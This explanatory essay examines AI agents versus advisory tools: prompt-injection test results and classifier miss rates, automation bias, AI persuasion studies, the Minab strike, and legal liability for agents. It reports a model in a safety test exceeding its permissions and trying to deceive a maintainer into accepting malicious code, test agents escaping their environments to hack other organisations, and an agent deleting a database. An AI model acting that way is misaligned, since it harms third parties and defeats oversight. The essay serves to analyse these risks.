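| Models and setting | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 in auto mode | 0% |
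| Latest Claude models, without permission checks | 0.09% on average |
| GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, with automatic review | 5.83% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, with full access | 19.03% |

These results show that both the model and the checks around it make a large difference. The comparison between companies needs some caution, because Anthropic paid for the test and OpenAI had updated its automatic review by the time Anthropic published the figures. The attackers had also developed their attacks against an older Claude model, Opus 4.7, rather than any of the models in the test.

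Zero successes in 720 attempts is a strong result, but it doesn't prove immunity. If attacks actually succeeded about 0.4% of the time, 720 independent attempts would still all fail roughly one time in twenty. The ten repetitions of each scenario were not fully independent, so the uncertainty is greater. Real attackers can also study the new defences and try again. In a separate exercise, the safety company Apollo Research inserted many kinds of artificial attack into records of coding work. Auto mode's classifier missed 12% of them at first and 7% after Anthropic strengthened it.

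None of these tests measured quite what Lanier had in mind. An advertiser can succeed without making an agent leak a password, as long as a seller's page influences which sparkling water the agent buys. The purchase would be within the agent's permissions and reasonably priced, and an approval prompt would look normal. A person browsing the same page could see the sales pitch and discount it, but the agent's user sees only what the agent chose.

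### The control that still works

Shneiderman was right to doubt that asking permission would solve the problem. He worried mainly that the requests would annoy people, but the greater danger is that people stop reading them. His prediction that delegation would make people anxious was less accurate. Most novices liked the agents they tried, and Yan's participants felt in control while approving actions they had never requested. Designers therefore can't rely on users to feel anxious when they are losing control.

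His demand for predictability is hard to meet for an agent that works for an hour in ways its user has never seen. But people can predict what an agent is unable to do. An agent without access to the live database can't delete it, whatever the agent infers from its instructions or reads on a web page. The software around the agent enforces this limit, so a user can rely on it without understanding the model.

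Maes's case for leaving the details to an agent holds up well where users can inspect the result and undo it. But inspecting and undoing don't offer much protection when an agent that strangers can influence makes a payment or discloses information. Requiring human approval only for such actions would reduce the number of prompts, but that may not be enough. Even early in their sessions, before fatigue set in, Anthropic's testers let through about five out of six dangerous commands.

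Bainbridge recommended a reliable automatic response for fast failures in industrial plants. If engineers could not provide one and the consequences of failure were unacceptable, she thought they should not build the process. An agent's owner can take the less drastic step of withholding access to a bank account or capping the possible loss, as Kasbah's price limits did. Such a cap still works when the user has stopped reading the prompts.

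## Do people trust these systems as much as they deserve?

Anthropic's testers approved most of the dangerous commands that appeared in a coding agent's approval prompts. A tool AI would run no commands, so it could cause harm only if someone acted on its advice. This protects people only if they can tell good advice from bad. Long before language models existed, psychologists were testing whether people could do this.

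### Too much trust and too little

*Humans and Automation* (Parasuraman and Riley, 1997) describes several ways people go wrong with automation. Misuse is relying on it so heavily that nobody notices when it fails. Disuse is neglecting automation that would have helped. Abuse is when designers and managers automate a job without considering how well people can do what remains, which Bainbridge had also criticized.

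False alarms are a common cause of disuse, often because designers ignore the rarity of the event they want to detect. Suppose a smoke detector catches 99% of fires and also sounds on 1% of the occasions when there is no fire. If there is a fire on one occasion in 10,000, a million occasions will produce 99 real alarms and 9,999 false ones. Fewer than one alarm in a hundred is real, so people have good reason to ignore the detector, but they may then ignore a real alarm too.

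*Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) separates trust from reliance. Trust is an attitude, a person's expectation that a machine or someone else will help them reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and they have something to lose. Reliance is what the person then does. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty relied on a navigation system that had malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Some paper-mill operators made the opposite mistake and rejected automatic controllers.

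Trust calibration is the match between how much people rely on a system and how reliable it is. Lee and See add two finer measures. Resolution is how much a person's trust differs between a more capable system and a less capable one. Specificity is whether a person trusts particular functions or the system as a whole.

These finer measures matter most to a reviewer. Someone who knows that a language model is right nine times in ten, and trusts it to that extent, is well calibrated on average. But the average doesn't show which answers are wrong. If accepting a wrong answer is as bad as rejecting a right one, the best policy for someone who knows only the average is to accept every answer.

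### A machine that could only advise

Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's advice, or miss what it fails to flag, instead of checking. In *Does automation bias decision-making?*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) looked for it in a simulated cockpit where the computer could not act. Skitka's NASA report, *Automation*, describes the procedure.

Eighty students each flew eight short simulated flights. They had to keep a moving target centred with a joystick, press a button when they passed each landmark on a map, and press another when a gauge entered its red zone. Half of the students had a computer aid that announced these events and recommended a response. The researchers told these students that the aid could be wrong but that the other instruments were always right. Of 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction on another six.

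| Average per student | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| **Correct responses to the 88 ordinary events** | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| **Missed events, out of the 6 the aid did not announce** | 2.4 | 0.2 |
| **Wrong instructions followed, out of 6** | 3.9 | None given |
| **Correct responses to all 100 events** | 88.7 | 83.7 |

Aviation Today's *Safety in avionics blindly following the computer* (2000) reports that students with the aid missed 41% of the events it did not announce, while students without it missed 3% of the same events. Students with the aid also followed its wrong instructions 65% of the time, even though the correct reading was on the same screen.

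In Skitka, Mosier and Burdick's study, people with the aid scored better over all 100 events than people without it. They gave about eleven more correct responses on the 88 ordinary events and about six fewer on the twelve where the aid failed. The paper's report that people without the aid outperformed those who had it is true only of those twelve events. Whether the gain outweighs the loss depends on which events matter most.

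The aid's instructions were right 94% of the time, but the students' average guess was 82%. They trusted it less than it deserved, yet still followed most of its wrong instructions. Students who felt that the aid let them off-load responsibility made more errors of both kinds.

Skitka then tried several remedies on 144 more students. Adding a second crew member made no difference, nor did displaying the word "Verify" beside each instruction or telling people in training that they must check. Students whose training explained automation bias followed an average of 2.6 of the six wrong instructions, compared with 3.8 after ordinary training, but they missed just as many unannounced events.

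Pilots made the same kind of mistake in a more realistic simulator. The experimenters reminded them beforehand that five other indicators would help confirm an engine fire. When a false fire message appeared, nearly all of them shut down an engine. They later said on a questionnaire that the message alone would not have been enough to diagnose a fire.

The aid had the role that Karnofsky wanted for tool AI. The students could see whether it was right by glancing at a gauge, an unusually easy check that experts reviewing a plan for a power grid do not have.

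### When checking makes the results worse

Suppose advice is right 90 times in 100. A reviewer corrects half of the ten wrong answers but also overrules 10% of the ninety correct ones:

correct answers after review = 90 + 5 − 9 = 86

Accuracy has fallen from 90% to 86%, although the reviewer caught half of the mistakes. In general, let *a* be the share of advice that is right, *f* the share of wrong advice that the reviewer corrects, and *w* the share of right advice that the reviewer overrules. Review improves accuracy only if

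(1 − a) × f > a × w

The better the advice, the harder this condition is to meet. For a reviewer who corrects half of the errors, the limits are:

| Advice that is right | Share of right advice the reviewer can overrule before review does harm |
|---|---|
| 80% | 12.5% |
| 90% | 5.6% |
| 99% | 0.5% |

A reviewer whose skill stays the same can therefore go from useful to harmful as the machine improves. In the example, nine of the reviewer's fourteen interventions were mistakes. A manager who saw these figures would be tempted to drop the review, and a reviewer who saw them might stop disagreeing with the machine. Either way, people would lose the practice they need to recognise a bad answer.

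But the accuracy figure counts every mistake equally. Suppose software recommends sending 100 hospital patients home, and ten of them are seriously ill. Without review, all ten go home. With the same reviewer, five ill patients go home and nine healthy ones spend an unnecessary night in hospital. If sending an ill patient home is as bad as 100 unnecessary nights, review cuts the total harm from the equivalent of 1,000 unnecessary nights to 509. Review is worthwhile as long as sending an ill patient home is more than 1.8 times as bad as an unnecessary night.

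Taking away an AI's advice can lead to more mistakes than relying on it too much. BrainFacts' *Why AI Can Push You to Make the Wrong Decision at Work* describes a 2023 study in which 40 clinicians looked for torn ligaments in knee scans. AI raised their accuracy from 87.2% to 96.4%, even though the researchers attributed almost half of the remaining mistakes to automation bias.

### When the adviser can argue

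Skitka's aid displayed brief instructions, but a language model can also argue for its advice. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared language models' arguments with those of skilled people. Participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text for a median of 14 minutes, and then rated their agreement again.

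The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. They chose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research each and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. They moved opinion 8.3 points further than a chat about something else did, and the AI models moved it 4.6 points further still.

The models' advantage came mainly from volume. They wrote 294 words per reply, almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited a model to human length and speed, its checkable factual claims fell from about 37 per conversation to about 12, and it only tied with debaters who had received extra coaching.

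Participants were poor at noticing false claims. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate barely correlated (0.05) with whether participants felt the persuader had lied or made things up. Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion and with participants' feeling that they had learned a lot. A reviewer who judges a tool's advice by how informative it seems would therefore learn little about whether it is true.

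In another experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. A conversation with a model raised the average gift by about 21p, and one with a professional fundraiser raised it by about 7p.

Most of these effects faded. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again after five to ten months, AI's effect on opinion had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The effect on donations was undetectable after about four and a half months. This is reassuring about elections a year away, but less so when people act on a tool's advice the same afternoon.

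Covert persuasion is much weaker than open persuasion. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, randomly assigned 3,160 people to different chatbots for eight weeks. One chatbot argued against its users' view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. This shifted opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, while a single openly persuasive conversation shifted it by 21. Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracy, because a chatbot can't force people into such a conversation. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, also argues that the persuasive power seen in studies has not appeared outside them.

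Both findings ease the worry about mass manipulation more than the worry about tool AI. Someone who asks a tool for a recommendation has chosen to consider its argument, so the open conversation is the closer comparison. The person may also have no existing opinion to defend, as when choosing between two unfamiliar suppliers.

Gorodnichenko and Heil (2026) studied this ordinary kind of advice in *What Would Jeeves Do?*, a survey of about 4,000 Americans. Some respondents talked to an AI assistant for up to five minutes about inflation and their household budget, and it generally recommended spending less. The advice changed how their inflation expectations affected their planned and actual spending, but left their understanding of economic concepts largely unchanged. The advice may have been sensible, but people acted on it without becoming better able to judge it.

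A system can also try to persuade the person who is supposed to stop it. The UK AI Security Institute's *What have we learnt about how AI systems can influence people?* (2026) describes one of the institute's tests, in which a model working on a cybersecurity challenge went beyond its permitted actions. The model tried to deceive the maintainer of an open-source project into accepting malicious code, a tactic known as social engineering. That model was acting as an agent, but a tool that only writes reports could deceive people in the same way.

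### Explanations, confidence and a human manner

An explanation gives a reviewer something to check, but it also gives the system more claims to persuade with. In Hackenburg's experiments, the total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. The form of the explanation seems to matter. BrainFacts also describes hiring research in which people resisted bad recommendations better when the software rated candidates on several factors instead of giving one overall score. Reminding people that they were responsible for the final decision did not help. Separate ratings let a reviewer compare each part of the advice with the application, while a longer argument may make the advice more convincing without making it easier to check.

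Confident wording can affect whether people accept advice, regardless of its reliability. Lee and See cite research in which dominant people preferred a computer that used phrases such as "You should definitely do this", and submissive people preferred "Perhaps you should do this". Confident language doesn't explain the models' success against the debaters, since the models used fewer emphatic words than people did. An accurate probability that each answer is correct would be more useful than either style. But people would still have to act on it, and Skitka's students often followed the aid when it contradicted instruments they knew to be perfect.

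People can even trust AI more when it misleads them. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had 3,996 Americans discuss a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with an AI model. The researchers told the models to argue for or against the theory and allowed them to lie. The models could raise belief as well as lower it. People who heard the case for the conspiracy rated the model as more informative, and reported more trust in AI, than people who heard the case against. In this experiment, the developers' safeguards protected people better than people's own judgement did. An instruction to give only accurate information greatly weakened the false arguments, and one model, GPT-5.2, almost always refused to make them.

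Shneiderman objected to human-like interfaces partly because they mislead users about what a program can do. *Whale You Go Green?* (2026), a study of talking avatars, offers some support for his concern, citing earlier research in which human-like cues made people more compliant. But a plainly mechanical manner has its own problem. In experiments reported in Tomaino's *From People to Prompts* (2026), a language model wrote every reply, while some participants believed they were talking to an AI and others to a person. Those who believed it was an AI argued back less and were persuaded more. Many people in the pilot studies saw little point in arguing with an AI because they thought its position was fixed.

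The slowed-down model persuaded Hackenburg's participants less than the fast one, even though they rated it as more human-like. A face, a belief about who is writing and a human pace may each have different effects, so "human-like" is too broad a category to call good or bad for trust. These experiments measured how far people changed their minds, but not whether they became better at rejecting bad advice.

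Warnings can also make people discount everything a chatbot says, which lowers their trust without helping them pick out the false claims. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) found that a brief general warning before a conversation made people harder to persuade. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) found that a label alone did little, but showing people the chatbot's persuasive aim and its exact instructions reduced persuasion on all 60 policy issues. Such disclosure works only when somebody has written the aim down, so it would miss a goal that a tool had picked up in training, which is what Bengio fears.

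### The school in Minab

US forces used machine advice at great speed in the war on Iran that began in February 2026. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that US and Israeli forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours with the help of Maven, a command and intelligence platform that Palantir supplies. *Pentagon Report* (Turse, 2026) covers the US military's finding that one of its own missiles hit a primary school in the city of Minab because of a "targeting error".

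The number of deaths is uncertain. Turse reported at least 175 in March, and a United Nations mission later counted 157. IBTimes UK's *Pentagon Blames AI System for Deadly US Strike* (2026) put the number of schoolchildren killed at 123.

The software's role is still in dispute because the Pentagon had not released its full findings by late November. IBTimes UK described an unreleased review that reportedly blamed outdated intelligence, cuts to staff who work to prevent civilian harm, and reliance on Palantir's system. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) repeated a Bloomberg report that Maven had recommended the school as a target. David Petraeus, a retired US general, said he believed a person had made the final decision.

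Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, as Outlook India reported in September 2026 in *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery*. Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's Claude at the time. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision, and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had in the strike. The Next Web carried his remarks in *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used...*

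A person can make the final decision and still accept the machine's recommendation uncritically, so neither Petraeus's belief nor Amodei's statement shows how much anyone checked. The pace doesn't show this either, because although a thousand targets in a day is one every 86 seconds, a hundred teams sharing the work could have spent more than two hours on each. Nobody outside the military knows how long the reviewers of this target had, or what they looked at. Former officials told O'Connor that the systems had largely worked as programmed and that the people behind them may have been unable to keep up.

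If the reports of outdated intelligence are right, more time might not have helped reviewers. A reviewer who checked the recommendation against the same old records would have found no discrepancy. Skitka's students could catch the aid's mistakes because their gauges were independent of it. The reviewers would have needed an equally independent source, such as a recent image of the building.

*When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026) found no evidence for the claim that Maven's AI had made targeting more accurate or reduced harm to civilians. A rise in deaths doesn't prove that the recommendations got worse, because a system that speeds up targeting can increase the number of strikes. Deaths from the additional strikes would still be a harm of using the advice, even if each recommendation were as good as before.

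### How much protection a reviewer adds

Limiting a system to giving advice still leaves the problem of trust, because it prevents harm only when people reject the bad advice. Suppose a system chooses a harmful action once in every 1,000 decisions. Over a million decisions, it would cause 1,000 harmful actions as an agent acting alone, and about 650 as a tool whose users followed its mistakes as often as Skitka's students did.

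Reviewers can do much better than this when they have an independent test, as when a programmer runs suggested code in a sandbox before using it. They may do worse when they have only the tool's explanation and its input data. An agent's actions can also be checked automatically, and with a good check, such as Anthropic's classifier, an agent could be safer than a tool whose user no longer checks its output.

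## Who answers for what an agent does

A person who acts on a tool's bad advice has made a decision, and others can ask why. When an agent acts by itself, its user, its developer and the business on the other side of the transaction can each deny having chosen the action. In a 1995 remark that Rogers repeats, Maes said people would question who was responsible for an agent's actions, especially if it used too much machine time or bought something its owner didn't want.

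Maes and Shneiderman returned to the subject in their closing statements in 1997. Shneiderman said that talk of "intelligent, autonomous agents" weakened human responsibility by encouraging people to hold the computer responsible, when programmers or operators were the real cause of its failures. He was also disturbed that the organisers of a conference on autonomous agents had refused to include supervision among its topics. Maes agreed that people should take responsibility for their agents, because they have delegated tasks to software that runs on their behalf. But in the transcript by Shneiderman and Maes, she says she doesn't see why the problem is "specific to agents as opposed to software in general".

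Maes's rule requires a person to answer but doesn't specify which person. Shneiderman's story of the blurred photographs shows why deciding can be hard. He took part of the blame because he hadn't explained the camera's autofocus to Wexelblat. He thought Wexelblat might share the blame as the direct user, and the manufacturer might share it for a design that gave no warning. All three could have helped prevent the problem, because the autofocus followed a fixed rule that somebody could have explained. An LLM agent's choice may not follow such a rule.

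### Four barriers to accountability

In 1996, the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum, who also wrote with Friedman about user autonomy, described four reasons why nobody may end up answering for harm that involves a computer. Her concern came partly from the Therac-25 disaster, in which a radiation therapy machine gave six patients massive overdoses between 1985 and 1987. Cooper, Laufer and colleagues (2022), including Nissenbaum, apply the same four reasons to machine learning.

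The first barrier is "many hands". Programming errors contributed to the Therac-25 overdoses, but engineers had also removed hardware safety devices found in earlier models, and hospital staff had become used to overriding cryptic error messages. Each group could blame another. An LLM agent involves even more people, including those who trained the model, those who wrote the software around it, the user, and sometimes a stranger who planted instructions on a web page.

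Bugs are another barrier to accountability, because people who regard them as inevitable tend to treat the harm they cause as bad luck. A developer of an LLM agent can similarly describe a harmful action as part of a normal error rate. Nissenbaum's third barrier is blaming the computer as if it were a moral actor. Replit's agent explained that it had "panicked" after it deleted a database, and that wording makes it easy to blame the agent. The last barrier is ownership without liability, when a company claims the rights to its software and the profits from it but uses the licence to disclaim responsibility for what the software does.

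By accountability, Nissenbaum meant more than paying compensation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Computing and Moral Responsibility* distinguishes legal liability from being answerable, which means having to explain what happened and why. A company could refund all of its agent's mistaken purchases without ever finding out why the agent made them.

People can also misattribute responsibility to someone who had little control over an automated system, as Elish (2019) describes in *Moral Crumple Zones*. While a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, a moral crumple zone protects the technology's reputation at the expense of the nearest human operator. Slate's *Why do blame humans when automation fails?* (2016) gives the example of the airline pilot, who is legally responsible for the aircraft even while software controls almost everything it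 does.

In 2018, a self-driving Uber test car in Arizona killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked a bicycle across the road. The car's software had detected her more than five seconds earlier but failed to identify her correctly, and Uber had disabled the car's built-in emergency braking for times when Uber's own system was driving. Prosecutors decided not to charge Uber, but the safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. Vasquez was partly at fault because she had been looking at a phone, but Uber had given her the sort of passive monitoring job that Bainbridge thought people do badly.

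An approval step could put a user in the same position. If one of the dangerous commands that Anthropic's testers approved had destroyed a customer's data, the developer could have produced a log showing that a person had clicked "allow", whether or not that person had a realistic chance of noticing the danger.

### Contracts that software makes

American law dealt with the mistaken purchase in Maes's example soon after the debate. In 1999, the commission that drafts model laws for US states approved the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA). Every state except New York has since adopted it, and New York has its own law on electronic signatures and records. UETA defines an "electronic agent" as a program, or other automated means, that someone uses to start an action or respond to a message without human review. Kasbah's haggling agents would fit this definition. Under UETA, two electronic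 agents can form a binding contract even if nobody on either side knows about the deal.

The drafters' official comments call an electronic agent a tool and hold its user responsible for the results. This is very close to Maes's position. But the drafters also anticipate that, within the law's useful life, artificial intelligence might produce programs that act autonomously, and they leave courts to interpret the definition of an electronic agent accordingly.

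UETA also has a rule for mistakes. Suppose a shopper wants one case of sparkling water, types 11 by accident, and the shop's website takes the order without offering a chance to check it. The shopper can cancel the mistaken order by doing three things:

1. Tell the shop promptly after discovering the mistake.
2. Take reasonable steps to return the water, or follow the shop's reasonable instructions for dealing with it.
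3. Not use the water or benefit from it.

If the website did offer a chance to correct the number, this right does not apply.

Now suppose the shopper asks an LLM agent for one case, and the agent orders 11. The rule covers an error an individual makes when dealing with someone else's electronic agent. Here the shopper's own software made the error, so the rule probably doesn't help. A confirmation page might not help either, because the agent can click through it without the shopper seeing it.

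The shopper would then have to rely on the general law of mistake. When only one party made a mistake, American courts usually release that party from the contract if the other had reason to know of the mistake, or if enforcing the contract would be unconscionable. An order for 11,000 cases should make a shop suspect a mistake, but an order for 11 looks normal. The shop's returns policy may therefore protect the shopper better than UETA does. A spending limit would be better still, since it could stop the order before any contract existed.

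### Blaming the chatbot

A company that deploys an AI system to deal with the public can less easily claim to be surprised by what the system does. In November 2022, Jake Moffatt needed to fly to a grandmother's funeral and asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. It replied that customers could apply for the reduced fare within 90 days of buying a ticket. The chatbot also linked to a page on the website where the airline said it would not give the discount after the trip. Air Canada refused to pay the difference.

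In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline argued that it was not liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. A small claims tribunal in British Columbia called this "a remarkable submission" because it implied that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to ensure its chatbot was accurate, and that customers had no reason to trust one part of its website over another. It awarded Moffatt about C$812, including interest and fees.

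The decision in Moffatt v. Air Canada doesn't bind other courts, and it applied existing law on negligent misrepresentation rather than any new rule for AI. The chatbot only gave advice and Moffatt bought the tickets himself, so Air Canada was held responsible for a tool. The tribunal still did not make Moffatt bear the loss for failing to check the advice, although people debating tool AI might treat the person who acts on advice as the one who decides.

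California has gone further with AB 316, a statute in force since January 1, 2026. It bars defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in their defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously. This removes Nissenbaum's third barrier, at least in its plainest form, from California's civil courts.

AB 316 doesn't make anyone automatically liable, however. Defendants can still argue that they didn't cause the harm, that they couldn't have foreseen it, or that someone else was at fault. The foreseeability argument could let developers invoke an agent's autonomy indirectly. They can't use "the agent decided to do it" as a defense, but they can argue that no reasonable developer would have predicted what it did. How much AB 316 changes will depend partly on whether courts require a developer to foresee the exact action or only the general kind of harm. A developer can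 easily foresee that an agent with a payment card might buy the wrong thing, even if nobody could predict which thing.

### Software as a defective product

It is difficult to prove that a software company was negligent when the company holds the evidence. In 1996, Nissenbaum proposed strict liability for defective consumer software, which would make the producer pay without proof of negligence. The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive adopts much of this idea and treats software, including AI systems, as a product. Member states must write the directive into national law by December 9, 2026, and the new rules apply to products that companies put on the market after that date.

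An injured person must normally show that the product was defective and that the defect caused the damage. If the technology makes this excessively difficult, a court can presume either of these, provided the claimant shows that it is likely. Courts can also order companies to disclose relevant evidence. When judging whether a product is defective, they must consider the effect of its ability to keep learning after sale. These provisions should make it harder for a company to avoid liability on the grounds that nobody can explain its model's behaviour.

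But people can claim under the directive only for death, injury, damage to property, and the loss of data that they don't use professionally. If an agent deletes a family's photographs, the family may have a claim. A company whose agent wipes its customer database would have to rely on its contract or other law. The directive doesn't cover purely financial losses, so the shopper couldn't use it to claim for ten extra cases of water.

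The European Commission proposed a second directive in 2022 to help people who claimed that someone had used AI carelessly, but withdrew it in 2025. Such claims still depend mostly on each country's law.

### Amazon against Perplexity

An American lawsuit tested who is acting when an agent uses a website. Perplexity, an AI company, makes a browser called Comet with an optional Assistant that can shop for its user. The user may welcome this, but Amazon does not want the Assistant inside its customers' password-protected accounts. Amazon sued Perplexity under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a federal anti-hacking law, and a similar California law.

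Amazon won at first. On March 9, 2026, Judge Maxine Chesney found "strong evidence" that Perplexity had used Amazon's systems without permission after Amazon told it to stop. As Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) explains, she relied on an earlier case in which Facebook sued the company Power Ventures. She barred Perplexity's agents from Amazon's systems and ordered Perplexity to destroy the Amazon data they had collected. The appeals court suspended the order while it considered the case.

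On August 4, the Ninth Circuit Court of Appeals cancelled the order. The decision turned on who had "accessed" Amazon's computers, and the court's answer depended on how the Assistant works:

1. The user tells the Assistant what to look for on Amazon.
2. The Assistant takes screenshots of the browser on the user's computer and sends them to Perplexity's servers.
3. Perplexity's servers send back instructions for navigating the site.
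4. The browser on the user's computer carries them out and communicates with Amazon.

Perplexity's servers never contacted Amazon's directly, whereas Power Ventures' systems had sent messages through Facebook. The court concluded that the user had accessed Amazon with the Assistant's help, and that the Assistant, however advanced, was "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes" (quoted in McCarthy, 2026, *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*).

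The court was using "tool" in a legal sense. In the AI safety debate, the Assistant would count as agent AI. A court can call a system a tool because the law doesn't regard it as a person, however much the system decides for itself.

The ruling is good for Perplexity, but if the user is the one who accesses the website, Amazon might try to hold the user responsible instead. In comments on McCarthy's post, the law professor Eric Goldman asks whether Amazon could bring hacking claims against shoppers. The judges read the law narrowly partly because they worried that Amazon's theory could expose ordinary users to criminal liability. But they also noted that Amazon could still regulate access through its terms of service for users.

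The court did not decide whether Perplexity could be liable for the Assistant's actions under other laws, including tort law, which covers wrongs such as negligence. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) adds that the result could be different for a company that had more control over its agent or whose servers contacted the website directly. A company could therefore change its legal position by moving the browser from the user's computer to its own servers, even if the user noticed no difference. That makes "access" a poor general test of who should answer for an agent's choices.

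The Ninth Circuit left its ruling in place on September 10, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). Eleven days later, Amazon filed an amended complaint that relied on contract law and accused Perplexity of misleading the appeals court. Amazon had also just blocked Muse, Meta's new assistant, from its store, complaining that Muse did not identify itself while browsing and appeared to store customers' login details. Meta had said at Muse's launch that the agent could not see people's passwords or payment methods. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amazon told shoppers in a pop-up that they had agreed to the conditions the agent was violating. The case against Perplexity is back in the district court, which has not yet reached a final decision.

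### When an agent escapes during testing

Sometimes it is clear who was in charge. In the summer of 2026, agents that OpenAI and Anthropic were testing escaped their test environments and hacked other organisations. No customer had set the task. The European dispute is about whether the law covers what a developer does during testing.

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful models to assess and reduce the risks they create, and the Commission has been able to enforce this since August 2. Both companies had voluntarily provided documents about the incidents, but the Commission's AI Office judged these insufficient and sent formal requests for information, according to a Euronews report recounted in Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026). In October, the Commission also called a special meeting of its scientific advisers to discuss incidents in which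 developers had lost control of models (European Commission's *AI Scientific Panel*).

The Commission is preparing formal investigations of both companies. These could begin in December or slip to January, according to a Bloomberg report summarised in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). A spokesperson said only that the Commission was assessing the companies' replies. If the Commission found a breach, it could fine a company up to 3% of its yearly sales.

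The companies' best defence may be that the Act generally does not apply to research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. This exemption lets developers experiment without first meeting all the rules for finished products, and some lawyers argue that it puts both incidents outside the Commission's authority.

The Commission can argue that the Act requires developers of the most powerful models to deal with serious risks from the models' development, as well as from their sale and use. This duty would mean little if it began only after testing. The exemption also does not cover tests in real-world conditions. A developer could answer that it never meant to test its agent on anyone else's systems. But if that answer succeeded, a developer whose test environment failed would be better protected than one that had openly planned a real-world trial. Whichever reading prevails,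 the organisations that the agents hacked may still have claims under ordinary national law.

### Does agency law fit AI agents?

Agency law already covers people who act on behalf of others, such as estate agents and employees. The person who delegates is called the principal. The agent's actions bind the principal if they fall within the authority the principal gave, or appeared to give. For instance, a shop may have to honour a refund that its manager promised, even if it had privately told the manager not to give refunds. The agent must be loyal to the principal and follow the principal's reasonable instructions.

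Noam Kolt's *Governing AI Agents* (2025) uses agency law to identify what can go wrong with AI agents. An agent often has information its principal lacks, has discretion over how to do the job, and may serve someone else's interests. An LLM agent booking a hotel might find a cheaper room but use its discretion to book a more expensive one because its developer earns a commission. Agency law would treat this as disloyalty, whereas the law of defective products barely covers it because the booking worked.

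In *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents without Intentions* (2024), Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin make perhaps the strongest case for using agency law to assign responsibility. Many laws depend on what a person intended, and they think current AI systems have no intentions in the human sense. A company could therefore escape liability by having an AI system do something that would be illegal if an employee did it on purpose. Ayres and Balkin would hold the people and organisations behind the system responsible and judge its conduct by objective standards, such as reasonable care, so a court wouldn't have to decide what, if anything, the AI was thinking.

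The strongest argument against applying agency law to AI agents is that a language model, unlike a human agent, cannot agree to take on duties, pay damages, lose a job, or go to prison. The *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, an influential 2006 summary of American law, therefore says that a computer program cannot be an agent in the legal sense. It treats a program as an instrument of the person who uses it, even when the program malfunctions in ways nobody expected.

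Kolt also doubts that the usual remedies for disloyal or careless agents would work on AI agents. An employer can offer a bonus, watch the employee, or threaten dismissal. Bonuses and threats may not influence an AI agent in the same way, and monitoring is difficult when its decisions are hard to interpret and it acts faster than anyone can follow. Kolt concludes that AI agents need new technical and legal infrastructure, including ways to make their activities visible to other people. Amazon raises a similar concern in a commercial setting when it complains that Muse does not identify itself.

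Agency law works best for outsiders who deal with an AI agent. A customer misled by an airline's chatbot shouldn't have to work out whether the airline, a software supplier or a model developer caused the mistake. The airline chose to put the chatbot on its website, so it can compensate the customer and then argue with its suppliers.

The comparison with an employer is much less helpful for dividing responsibility between a user and a developer. An employer who pays for an employee's mistake can retrain or dismiss the employee, but a consumer who pays for an AI agent's mistake cannot retrain the model. The developer can change it for everyone. Suppose a fault costs one user in 10,000 an average of $2,000. With a million users, the total loss is $200,000, or 20 cents per user. A developer that had to cover the losses would spend $50,000 to fix the fault. If each user bore the risk alone, nobody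 would spend an hour checking to avoid an expected loss of 20 cents, and the developer would have less reason to fix the fault.

### Is an agent different from other software?

Maes's view still holds in one important respect. A person or company has to answer for what an agent does, as with any other software. Courts and legislators have not let companies treat an AI system as the party at fault. Air Canada made that argument and lost, California has banned a version of it, and the Ninth Circuit and the *Restatement* both treat software as something a person uses.

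But agents do change how responsibility should be divided. A wrong total in a spreadsheet can be traced to the user who entered a wrong number or the manufacturer whose software added incorrectly. An LLM agent may choose a harmful action that neither the user nor the developer had in mind, even if the user's instruction was reasonable and the developer took reasonable care. The European Commission already says that a model's autonomy or use of tools can help place it in the AI Act's most strictly regulated group of models.

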